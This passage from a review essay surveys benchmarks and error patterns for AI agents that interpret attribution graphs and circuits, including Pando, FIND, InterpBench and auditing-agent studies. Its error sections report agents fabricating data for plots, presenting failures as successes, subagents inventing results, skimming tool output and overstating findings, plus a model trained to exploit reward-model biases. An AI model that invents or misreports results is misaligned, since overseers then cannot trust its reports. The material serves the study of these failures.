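| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
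| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Search over trees, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

When the model's explanations of its own decisions were true, questioning it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. Field F1 still reached only about 80 per cent, perhaps because ten tokens are too few to state a rule with three or four conditions. The investigator did worse with false explanations than with none.

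When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. They helped most when there were few examples. With three instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points.

Circuit tracing did not help. On average, it did 1.7 percentage points worse than no tool for models without explanations and 2.3 points worse for models with true explanations, although the paper describes the difference as within about one point. Both differences could be due to chance, since each average has a margin of error of about that size.

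The tree search in the last row was only 0.2 to 3.1 points less accurate than relevance patching, even though it used no information from inside the model. It sampled 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten cases and let them vote on each new case. It had the advantage of searching only trees, which is the form the planted rule took. Still, an investigator could apparently get much of the gradient methods' gain in accuracy by making better use of the same ten cases. The field F1 scores are stronger evidence for the gradient methods, because relevance patching beat the tree search by 5 to 10 points on that measure.

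Accuracy and field F1 also diverge as the trees get deeper. For models without explanations, relevance patching's lead in field F1 over using no tool grew from 6 points at depth 1 to 23 at depth 4, but its accuracy at depth 4 was only 60.8 per cent. Copying the decision on the most similar known case was 59.0 per cent accurate at that depth, which beat every method in the table except relevance patching.

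### What the model represents and what decides

Zhong and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing the information a model represents from the information its decision rule uses. A model given a description of a white BMW represents the colour and the brand whether or not its rule uses them. A tool that detects this representation will list features for BMWs and colours, and a reader can't tell which of them affect the decision.

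To test this explanation, the researchers calculated how much each tool's score for a field in 80 of the car models depended on which field it was, what value it had and whether it belonged to the rule. Belonging to the rule accounted for an additional 55.5 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19.0 per cent in ordinary-gradient scores. For the logit lens and several ways of ranking autoencoder features, it accounted for at most 2.3 per cent. The field's identity alone explained 46.8 per cent of the variation in logit-lens scores.

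In one ranking of autoencoder features, descriptions mentioned the car's condition about 110 times on average when the rule ignored condition and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned colour, even when colour helped decide the answer. This suggests a weakness in the analysis, which links a feature to a field only if the feature's description mentions that field, and so misses features with vague or wrong labels. The result is good evidence that labelled features do not show a reader which fields decide the answer, but weaker evidence that the features themselves lack this information.

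The analysis also left out circuit tracing. The graphs may have failed partly because of how GPT-5.1 received them. The ten graphs were too large for its input, so the researchers kept features relevant to the fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens, or 20,000 per graph. If they selected features by description, they would have favoured features about cars in general and could have removed a feature that combines drive and price but has an unrelated label. With the gradient methods, GPT-5.1 received one number per field and a hint that fields with higher numbers were more likely to be in the rule.

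A fairer comparison would summarise the graphs in the same way. Software could add up the influence of each field's tokens on the decision and report ten numbers. If those numbers identified the right fields, the problem would be how the graphs were presented. Zhong and colleagues name better presentation of circuit-tracing results as future work. Until someone tries it, Pando is evidence against giving a language model a shortened graph to read in one go, but it doesn't test an agent that can follow edges and intervene.

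### A search through 78 variants

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code try to build a better investigator. Starting from a combination of gradients and the model's own explanations, it tested 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600. It first used a quick test with four target models, but the same code scored 83.5 per cent in one run and 77.3 in another, so it switched to a test with 40.

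| Test | Relevance patching: accuracy | Final investigator: accuracy | Relevance patching: field F1 | Final investigator: field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (used for development) | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Films and policy | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| False explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

Most of the improvement came from changing how the investigator used existing information. Claude Code adopted relevance patching within minutes. Later it had software propose simple rules that fitted the ten cases, told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example, and showed only the four highest-scoring fields per case. It discarded more than 45 other variants, including ones based on autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. People did not tell Claude Code which methods to use, but it had the idea of proposing simple rules just after a prompt to "try more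 radical approaches".

Pursuing accuracy can make it harder to identify the mechanism. During the search, Claude Code told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed, which raised average accuracy by 0.6 points. In a published example, the true rule used drive, colour and horsepower. GPT-5.1 left out horsepower, although it had the second-highest gradient score, and stopped at "front-wheel drive and white", which predicted 75 per cent of new cases. But field F1 rose over the search as a whole, so the instruction may have removed more wrong fields than right ones.

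### Functions with known answers

An earlier benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), tested whether agents could work out known rules by experiment. It contains more than 2,000 functions, which range from arithmetic and rewriting words to facts such as the capital of a country. An agent chose inputs, ran the function on them, revised its hypothesis and wrote a description. It could not see inside the function, so the benchmark does not test whether agents can read internals. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

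The agents often found the general pattern but missed exceptions. One function gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that missed the exception would still be right for about 94 per cent of countries. For such functions, Schwettmann and colleagues included test cases from the exception. Pando uses random cases without this safeguard, so a rule can score well there while missing a rare combination.

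Scores also depended on the test. On the word-rewriting functions, GPT-4's code reproduced the outputs exactly in 23 per cent of cases, but its written descriptions passed in 82 per cent. To test a description, a judge only had to pick the matching example out of three, which is possible even when the description is imprecise.

Letting agents choose their own experiments did not always help either. Some functions respond to words connected with a hidden concept. GPT-4 described 56 per cent of these functions successfully when it chose which words to test, and 89 per cent when it received ten prepared words and could run no experiments. Agents tended to try common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the concept is spiders, whereas the prepared list always included two relevant words. On factual relations, prepared examples and experiments together worked best, at 92 per cent,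 compared with 74 for examples alone and 78 for experiments alone. An agent reading an attribution graph faces a similar problem when it has to find a second prompt that should activate a feature.

### Planting the steps as well as the rule

Even a perfect score on Pando would not show how the model reaches its decisions. For the invented tree, a model might look up a price limit for the type of drive and compare the price with it. Or it might subtract $20,000 from the price of every all-wheel-drive car and then compare all cars with a single limit of $40,000. Both methods use the same two fields and give the same decision for every car. Zhong and colleagues planted only the decisions, and don't claim that their models compute the tree question by question.

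Researchers can know a model's steps in advance only by building them in. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Researchers can check an explanation of the compiled model against the program.

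Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they do not spread several concepts over the same neurons. The researchers therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, using swaps between pairs of inputs. For example, one program marks each x and then computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For the tokens c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If it receives the marks from x, c, a instead, it outputs 1, 1/2 and 1/3. During training, the researchers made the same swap in the transformer component assigned to those marks and penalised any difference between the transformer's output and the program's.

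This alone does not stop other components from doing part of the work. *Strict interchange intervention training*, the method behind InterpBench, therefore also swaps the activations of components outside the circuit and penalises any effect on the answer. For a component U outside the circuit, a base input b and a source input s, the additional penalty is

Loss(y(b), M(b, s, U))

where y(b) is the correct answer for b, and M(b, s, U) is the transformer's output on b when U has its activation from s. In models trained without this penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the answer. With it, they had little effect.

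The method doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used it on 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program on new inputs. Another program did not compile in time, which left eight. Benchmarks built this way may therefore contain mainly mechanisms that are easy to plant.

Khan and colleagues tested their agents on small transformers from InterpBench. The circuits in these models have only 1.94 components on average, so an agent rarely has to follow a chain as long as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

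### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

Some evidence suggests that normally trained transformers can also contain simple programs like the planted ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed Tracr's approach by rewriting small, normally trained transformers as RASP programs. They then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient for the task. When the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the result was often a short, readable program.

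These transformers learned algorithmic tasks and formal languages, for which short programs exist. A general language model may solve even simple tasks with many overlapping partial rules, as ADAG's addition experiment suggested. InterpBench's training discourages such overlap by penalising any component that affects the answer from outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues checked the realism of their models in two ways. The weights of one of their transformers were distributed much like those of a normally trained one. A standard method for finding circuits also behaved more as it does on normal models when they ran it on their own models than when they ran it on compiled ones. But some components outside the circuit affected the output when their activations were set to zero instead of swapped or averaged. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be the complete mechanism, although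 many in the field consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

The method of planting can also change which tools succeed. On InterpBench, a circuit-finding method based on interventions clearly beat a simple one based on gradients. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until every swap gave the right result. Gradient methods did best in Pando, which didn't use such training. A ranking of tools on one kind of planted model may therefore not hold on another, let alone on models without planted mechanisms.

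Zhong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both argue that failures on planted models are informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a complicated natural one in a real model. That argument holds only if planting the rule doesn't make the tool's task harder, which it might for circuit tracing in Pando. The transcoders' features came from the original Gemma, and nothing in Gemma's original training would have favored a feature for the arbitrary combinations in a planted tree, such as white cars with front-wheel drive. A mechanism that Gemma learned in that training, like the step through Texas, was more likely to have its own features.

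Pando's training also changed only the attention weights that help determine where heads attend and what information they pass on. Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out part of what the models learned. This can't fully explain the poor result, because the usual form of relevance patching does the same. Training new transcoders on a few of the Pando models would show whether the old features were the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues instead mixed general text into the training to keep the models closer to the original Gemma. This did not make autoencoder features or the logit lens more useful, but they report no results for circuit tracing.

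## Errors that agents make when they read circuits

Benchmark scores show how often agents give wrong answers, but rarely why. The cause may be a badly chosen experiment, a result that the agent never read, or a conclusion that the results don't support. To tell these apart, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Several teams have done this for agents that audited models, ran interpretability experiments, or wrote research papers. Little of their work involves attribution graphs, so the table uses invented examples to show how each error might look on the Dallas graph.

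| Error | How it might look | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding to an early idea | The agent decides that Dallas leads directly to Austin and tests only that edge | Start a second run without the first run's notes, and compare |
| Reading part of a tool's output | It opens the first of six pages of nodes, and the Texas features are on the third | Compare the pages available with the pages opened |
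| Taking a label as proof | It reports a step through Texas because a feature has the label "Texas" | Try prompts on which the feature should be inactive |
| Skipping controls | It suppresses the Texas features, sees "Austin" fall and stops | Make an equally large change to unrelated features |
| Announcing a spurious result | A bug makes it compare a run with itself, and it reports a perfect match | Run the same code on a shuffled graph, where it should fail |
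| Filling gaps from prior knowledge | It describes a Texas step although the pruned graph has no Texas features | Ask for the node or experiment behind every step |
| Claiming more than the intervention showed | One swap works, and it writes that the model finds every capital by way of the state | Set each claim beside the prompts that the agent tested |
| Inheriting an error from the graph | Pruning removed an edge, and it reports that there is no connection | Prune the graph again with other settings |

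### Settling too early

Anthropic named fixation on early hypotheses as a weakness of its investigator agent in the reward-model game, and pooled many runs to counter it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full write-up, states that the outer agent that pooled the runs started from ten randomly chosen reports. Ten independent runs would include a correct report about 75 per cent of the time, but the outer agent won only 42 per cent of the time. Extra runs therefore help against fixation less than their number suggests, either because the runs tended to make the same mistakes or because the outer agent overlooked correct reports.

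The notes also cover another Anthropic agent, which designs tests for a behaviour that a person has described. Giving this agent an example of the behaviour made its tests worse. Boyer doesn't explain why, but the agent may have built all its tests around that example.

The fullest record of early commitment comes from research on subjects other than circuits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, and graphics processors for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For the second question, the agent searched the model's internals for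 a signal, which resembles reading a circuit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. When the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the tables project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed course, although more than 100 hours remained. It wrote a paper arguing that the signal it was looking for did not exist.

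The second project shows that an agent can also reject an idea too early. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas and tested them on small datasets with weak methods, so they discarded their best ideas first. An agent reading a circuit could reject a correct explanation in the same way. If a mechanism operates on 30 per cent of prompts, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that it operates on none of five randomly chosen prompts.

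Instructions did not stop the agents from rushing. Kirgis and colleagues had noticed the problem in pilot runs and required at least 48 hours of exploration, though a subagent (another model instance that the main agent can call) could waive the minimum. The agents also had other models review their drafts. Their own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They rarely gave the question to a subagent that had no information about the failed attempts, though they could have.

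One possible cause is that a language model takes its own earlier text, including its first interpretation, as input to later steps. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* describes such a pattern in 310 transcripts of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems, where one early reasoning error led to others. The assignment may also have contributed, because Kirgis and colleagues required the agents to submit a paper, which favours a paper reporting a negative result over an admission that the search was too short.

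### Results that the agent never opened

Boyer lists "not paging through tool results" among the weaknesses of Anthropic's agents. A tool returns the first part of a long list, and the agent continues as though it had seen everything. Unlike with a tool that cuts its list at ten, the agent could get the rest with one more call. In the same notes, Boyer mentions difficulty getting the agents to use their tools at all, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues later measured in AuditBench.

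The first page of a ranked list usually contains enough for a plausible account, and nothing in that account shows the agent that something is missing. This is a more likely explanation than a shortage of resources, at least for the newer agents. Both research projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the agent could check its balance at any time. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

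When the transcript of a long investigation grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which may omit the fact that five pages remain unread. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem with instructions. Their agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. The researchers attribute this to information the agents lost when the software condensed their transcripts.

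Reading only part of a tool's output does the most damage when the agent claims that something is absent. Suppose a tool returns 200 edges on ten pages and the agent opens one page. A strong edge on that page is evidence of a connection, whatever the other pages contain. But the statement "there is no direct edge from Dallas to Austin" is a guess about the 180 edges the agent did not read. Software can catch this error without judging the agent's reasoning, because the log records every call.

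### Labels and remembered facts

An agent tends to accept a feature's label if it fits the agent's explanation so far, even though other labels may also fit. If a feature is active on prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it could represent Texas, the American South or large American cities. Prompts about Atlanta and Chicago would distinguish between these labels, but more prompts about large Texan cities would not. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando chooses prompts that distinguish between possible labels.

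An agent can also ignore a feature because its label seems unrelated to the prompt. In ADAG's experiment on Qwen3 32B, silencing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" almost eliminated the answer "Austin" on the Dallas prompt. An agent that chose its experiments by label would probably have skipped that group. To guard against this, an agent could first test the groups with the largest estimated influence, whatever their labels.

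In a related error, an agent uses prior knowledge to fill in a step that it has not observed. An agent knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it can write a correct-sounding account of the Dallas graph without opening it, just as Claude could list most of a published circuit from memory. Prior knowledge is also one of the reasons to use agents. Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on DNA that behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing remarkable in these sequences, but an agent recognises them as the three stop codons, which mark where the code for a protein ends.

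A successful result may not show whether an agent discovered something in the data or recalled it from training. Goodfire asked its research agent, Scribe, to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and supplied the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Scribe picked out a feature that is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers had already described the same feature in the Evo 2 preprint. Scribe's plot of the feature's activity is direct evidence of what the feature responds to, but the case is weaker evidence that agents can discover features, because Scribe's underlying language model may have known about the preprint.

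### False discoveries

Goodfire concluded in 2025 that research agents are biased towards optimism, and described three forms of it:

- *Shortcutting*: an agent that can't get real results produces substitutes. One justified a plot of invented data by explaining that it could not download the dataset, so it would draw the expected trend.
- *P-hacking*: an agent presents a failure as a success. It might call an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or build its write-up around the one input in 100 that worked.
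- *"Eureka"-ing*: an agent takes a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting an accuracy of 100 per cent without suspicion.

Goodfire's explanation is that research has no equivalent of the software tests that a coding agent can run until they pass. A research agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is complete and whether a surprising result is right, and models have had far less training data for this than for writing software.

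Searching widely makes false discoveries more likely, even if the agent reports everything honestly. If an agent tests 20 irrelevant features, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Boyer lists several faults in the plans of Anthropic's test-designing agent, including too many metrics and samples that were too small, which together make such errors more likely. Repeating the successful test on new prompts would remove most of these errors.

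Goodfire illustrates these errors but does not say how often they occur, and its agents ran on older models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied in 2026 behaved better in this respect. The researchers reviewed the raw model calls and all the code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting data to support a more attractive conclusion. Instead, the agents tended to give up attractive claims for negative ones. In the personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned its main claim. In the tables project, a replication seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

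This record covers only a few runs, and the researchers' definition leaves out milder faults. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought its results clearly came from choices made after the fact. An agent can log every experiment truthfully and still choose its measure after seeing which one gives a result.

The logs also contained five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five. On a circuit task, a main agent without such instructions might pass on an invented intervention as fact. Adding another model as a checker doesn't fully solve the problem, because the checker can make the same mistake. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, about MechEvalAgent, describes evaluation agents that hallucinate, such as one that claims there was an ablation study (an experiment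 that removes components to see what changes) when the code shows there wasn't. Searching the log for the corresponding call shows whether a claimed experiment was run.

### A pattern that belonged to the graph

One case that directly involves attribution graphs comes from a self-published report of May 2026, which an automatic filter on the forum LessWrong rejected. The author built graphs for Gemma 2 2B with circuit-tracer to test whether the model organises its knowledge of cities by country. For each candidate next word in a graph, such as "Sydney" or "Canberra", the author listed every feature's direct effect on that word's score, then compared the lists by cosine similarity.

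Within a single graph, six pairs of cities from the same country had an average cosine of 0.921. Pairs from different countries, taken from different graphs, averaged 0.029. Three instances of Claude with different reviewing instructions examined the data over several rounds and accepted the result as a sign that the model groups cities by country. The author believed it too, then gave the data to GPT-5.4, which pointed out a *confound*. The same-country pairs also came from the same graph, which could by itself explain their higher cosine.

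Two words in one graph share the prompt, the active features and the strength of each feature's activation, so their lists of feature contributions can be very similar. Suppose three features that promote any large city contribute 5, 4 and 3 to each of two city names, and each name also receives 1 from a feature for its own country. The lists are then (5, 4, 3, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 50/51, or about 0.98, even though the cities are in different countries.

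To separate the two differences, the author needed pairs with only one of them. Before running a new experiment, the author wrote down that a result above 0.5 would confirm the pattern and one below 0.1 would refute it. The experiment compared each city with itself across 14 graphs from differently worded prompts about four countries, and the average was 0.019.

| | Same country | Different countries |
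|---|---|---|
| Same graph | 0.921 | – |
| Different graphs | 0.019 (same city) | 0.029 |

The empty cell, a comparison of two cities from different countries in the same graph, would have tested the original claim most directly. Such a pair shares everything except the country, so a cosine near 0.9 would have shown that the graph was responsible for the similarity. An agent could have run this control on existing graphs.

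In the new result, a city resembled itself in another prompt no more than it resembled a city in another country, so the measure could hardly have detected a shared country. Perhaps few features were active on both prompts, or the software matched features wrongly between graphs. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma fails to group cities by country. The author draws a similarly narrow conclusion, and also notes that the records for the 14 graphs don't identify the exact version of the code.

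The report is very weak evidence about AI reviewers. It is a single case, told by the person who ran it, and nobody has replicated it. GPT-5.4 belonged to a different model family from the earlier reviewers, but it was also seeing the data for the first time, and a new instance of Claude might have noticed the same flaw. Nobody counted the flaws that GPT-5.4 missed in other work or the sound claims it would have disputed. Goodfire's similar anecdote, in which GPT-5 found an error in experiment code by Claude Sonnet 4, has the same limits. The argument about the confound is stronger, because anyone can check it against how circuit-tracer builds a graph.

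The claim's history also suggests how review can mislead. The session that produced it rejected four other claims but kept this one. A claim that survives many rounds with the same reviewers may be sound, or it may have a kind of flaw that they do not notice.

### Different pruning, different circuit

Some errors are in the graph before the agent reads it. The agent can't see past error nodes or frozen attention patterns, and if it receives only the pruned graph, it can't see what pruning removed. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much the last of these matters. The method builds one attribution graph, prunes it with B different pairs of thresholds for nodes and edges, and calculates a stability score for each edge e:

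s(e) = (number of pruned versions that contain e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the *core*. Other edges with a score of at least 0.5 are *contingent*, and Parekh calls the rest *noise*.

The node and edge thresholds have to vary in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, and another keeps many nodes but fewer edges. If each setting were stricter than the last on both thresholds, the core would be identical to the strictest version and the comparison would add nothing.

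Parekh used nine settings and compared the resulting versions by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two versions share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.33 for Gemma-2 2B on 50 prompts and 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B on 20. If two versions have 300 edges each, an overlap of 0.33 means they share 150. But overlap also falls when versions differ in size. If one version has 100 edges and all of them appear in another with 300, the overlap is again 0.33, although the two do not conflict. Since the settings were chosen to produce different versions, two readers who both used settings close to the defaults would probably agree more.

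The strongest edges were much less sensitive. The core was about one-fortieth the size of the set of all edges that appeared in any version, yet it contained 81 per cent of the graph's total edge weight for Gemma and 89 per cent for Llama. An agent that reports only the main path may therefore be fairly safe. The weaker edges vary between versions, and they can determine, for example, whether the Dallas graph includes a shortcut. It is unclear how much weight these edges have. For a smaller test with three settings, the paper reports 78 per cent of the influence for the core and 45 per cent for the contingent edges, which cannot be shares of the same total.

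"Noise" is also too strong a word for an unstable edge. The three settings in the test ranged from strict to permissive, so an edge that scored below 0.5 was one that only the most permissive setting kept. Such an edge might still be a small but real part of the computation.

Parekh tested the core by copying its nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the model's scores moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes, 1.6 for other nodes of similar influence and 34.2 for all the nodes in any version. The core as a whole clearly matters, but stability is a poor guide to which single edges matter, because its rank correlation with the effect of removing an edge was only 0.29 in an approximate test.

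The study has one author and covers two small models on short factual prompts, so the figures may not carry over to larger models or longer tasks. The method is still a practical way to check agents, since the extra pruning took only 0.19 seconds per graph. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the edges behind a summary such as "Dallas activates Texas, which promotes Austin" survived all nine settings or just one. An agent could report the stability score of every edge it mentions.

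Re-pruning exposes only errors caused by pruning. All nine versions have the same prompt, transcoders and frozen attention patterns, so a mistake caused by any of these appears in every version. The country pattern would probably have passed this check, because every version would still have come from the same prompt. An agent has to build new graphs to find that kind of error.

### Claiming more than the intervention showed

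An agent can run a sound experiment and then describe its result too broadly. In the tables project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's own reviewing subagent had objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish this, but it listed the objection among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

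Caveats did not solve the problem. Africa found that heavy hedging in the personas paper often obscured what the agent had done and found. When an agent hedges every sentence, readers can't tell which claims are weak. Stating which experiment supports each claim, and on how many prompts, would be more useful.

An agent summarizing an experiment on the Dallas graph can overstate the result in several small steps. Suppose the agent suppresses the Texas features and "Austin" becomes less likely. It has shown that changing these features affects the answer on this prompt. The claim "the model uses its knowledge of Texas" also requires evidence that the features represent Texas, and "the model gets to Austin mainly through Texas" requires an experiment on the rival route. A claim about how the model finds capitals in general requires other prompts. The error may be easy to make because each version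 sounds like a slightly better summary of the same result.

The report on city names avoided this in its second experiment by deciding beforehand what each outcome would mean. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent similarly registered its hypotheses in advance, and it reported a negative result. But its experiments were too small to support its conclusions, so advance registration does not make up for a weak test.

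### Errors that people make too

Human analysts share most of these errors. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker warns that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research without good grounding. Ameisen and colleagues misread one of their own addition features. Parekh criticizes human researchers for typically publishing one pruned graph without saying how much depends on the thresholds. People also skip controls, cling to their first idea and overstate their results. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its investigator's failures mirror those of human auditors.

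Other errors are peculiar to agents, or at least much more common in them than in people. A subagent may report an experiment that never took place, with no sign of a motive, whereas a person rarely does this except to deceive. An agent may skim a long list and continue as if it had read everything, while people usually know when they have skimmed. It may also lose half of a project's history when its notes become too long, which doesn't happen to people. Finally, it may use what it learned about a circuit in training without mentioning it, though a person who has read a paper about the circuit can normally say so.

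Runs of the same model have identical weights, so agreement among five runs is weaker evidence than agreement among five human analysts, even if the analysts come from one laboratory and have similar training. The three Claude reviewers of the city data all missed the same flaw, although they had different instructions.

Experienced researchers cannot easily predict which errors an agent will make. Before the two research projects began, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the reviewers' criticisms largely supported this prediction. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of them, but the agents resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that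 ran them.

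## What it costs people to check an agent's account

An account with errors like these can still save time if people can find the errors without redoing the whole analysis. The saving depends on how many hours it takes to check the account compared with reading the graph by hand. We know roughly how long reading a graph takes, but almost nothing about how long checking an agent's account takes.

### One to two hours per graph

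The usual estimate for reading a graph by hand comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours". Testing the account by intervention can take longer. The estimate applies only when the method works, as it did for about a quarter of their prompts, and the reader has already learned to use a fairly complicated interface.

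*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* cites the same passage for the claim that "fully annotating" a graph can take one to two hours, but Lindsey's team wrote about getting a clear picture, not labelling everything. Anthropic's shorter summary of the research gives a higher figure, "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. All of these figures are estimates by people who developed or used the method, not results from timed experiments.

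Automatic annotation costs between 3 and 61 cents per graph. If a researcher's time costs $80 an hour, an invented figure, reading by hand is between about 130 and 5,300 times as expensive. But after two hours the researcher has followed the edges and knows which labels are doubtful, whereas the pipeline produces named groups that nobody has tested. The full cost of automatic annotation therefore includes paying someone to check whether those groups are right.

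### Five questions about one claim

Suppose an agent writes that a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" mainly through its Texas features, because suppressing them lowered the probability of "Austin" from 40 to 12 per cent. A reviewer can check this claim at five levels. The table gives rough guesses, not measurements, of how long each level takes for one claim on a small open model.

| Question | Reviewer's time | Skill | Computing |
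|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited evidence exist? | 1–2 minutes | Reading a log | None |
| Does the intervention reproduce? | 1–2 minutes with a complete log, an hour or more without one | Some programming | A few model runs |
| Does the result support the claim? | 5–15 minutes | Training in how graphs and interventions work | Usually none |
| Did the agent exclude rival explanations? | An hour or more | Research experience | Tens of model runs |
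| Does the claim hold on new prompts? | Half an hour to several hours | Knowledge of the task and of experimental design | Hundreds of runs, perhaps new graphs |

To check a number in an agent's account, a reviewer has to trace it to the experiment that produced it, because finding it in the log is not enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that their unsupported numbers were mostly real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the agents' files for the numbers misses almost all of these errors, since the values are there. In the example, the log might contain a drop from 40 to 12 per cent, but from an experiment that suppressed "Dallas" instead of "Texas".

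Rerunning an experiment is mostly work for a computer, and it can succeed even when the conclusion is wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers by agents that chose their own research questions. A reviewer reran the code for every first draft and reproduced the reported numbers, and in one case the whole paper, byte for byte. Yet four of the five drafts needed major revision, and their main faults were in the interpretation, which rerunning the code does not check. One agent had tested a correction where there was little to correct, so its finding of no effect was largely predictable. Another had audited labels against the same database they came from.

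To judge whether a result supports a claim, the reviewer has to know which results the method guarantees. In their experiments, Lindsey and colleagues hold features at their altered values up to a chosen *intervention layer*, which prevents indirect effects before that layer. Any direct effect on a feature in those early layers must therefore agree with the graph. If an agent's intervention layer is 10 and it reports that suppressing "Dallas" weakened a Texas feature in layer 6, the result is no evidence for the graph. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two layer numbers in the log, but one who doesn't know about the guarantee will probably count the result as confirmation.

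Rival explanations take longer to check because somebody has to think of them first. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of reward models. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Steering against the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", which is evidence that it recommended chocolate partly to exploit those biases. But the graph showed that this path was quite weak. Stronger paths ran to "chocolate" from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which suggests that training had also given the model a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. If an agent's account reported only the first cause, a reviewer would find the second by looking at the strongest inputs to the answer that the account leaves out.

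New prompts can change an account just as much. On ordinary text, one feature in the same model responded almost only to passages about a fictional study of reward-model biases. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active on all of them. Without that formatting, it was active on one. Software can run such a test in minutes once a person has thought of comparing the two formats.

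Other claims hold only some of the time. Lindsey's team found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but they saw features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems. An agent that read one successful graph could easily write that the model plans its rhymes, and a reviewer who checked only that graph would find no reason to object. Haklay and colleagues needed 150 new texts to question the published label of a single attention head.

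### Nobody seems to have timed it

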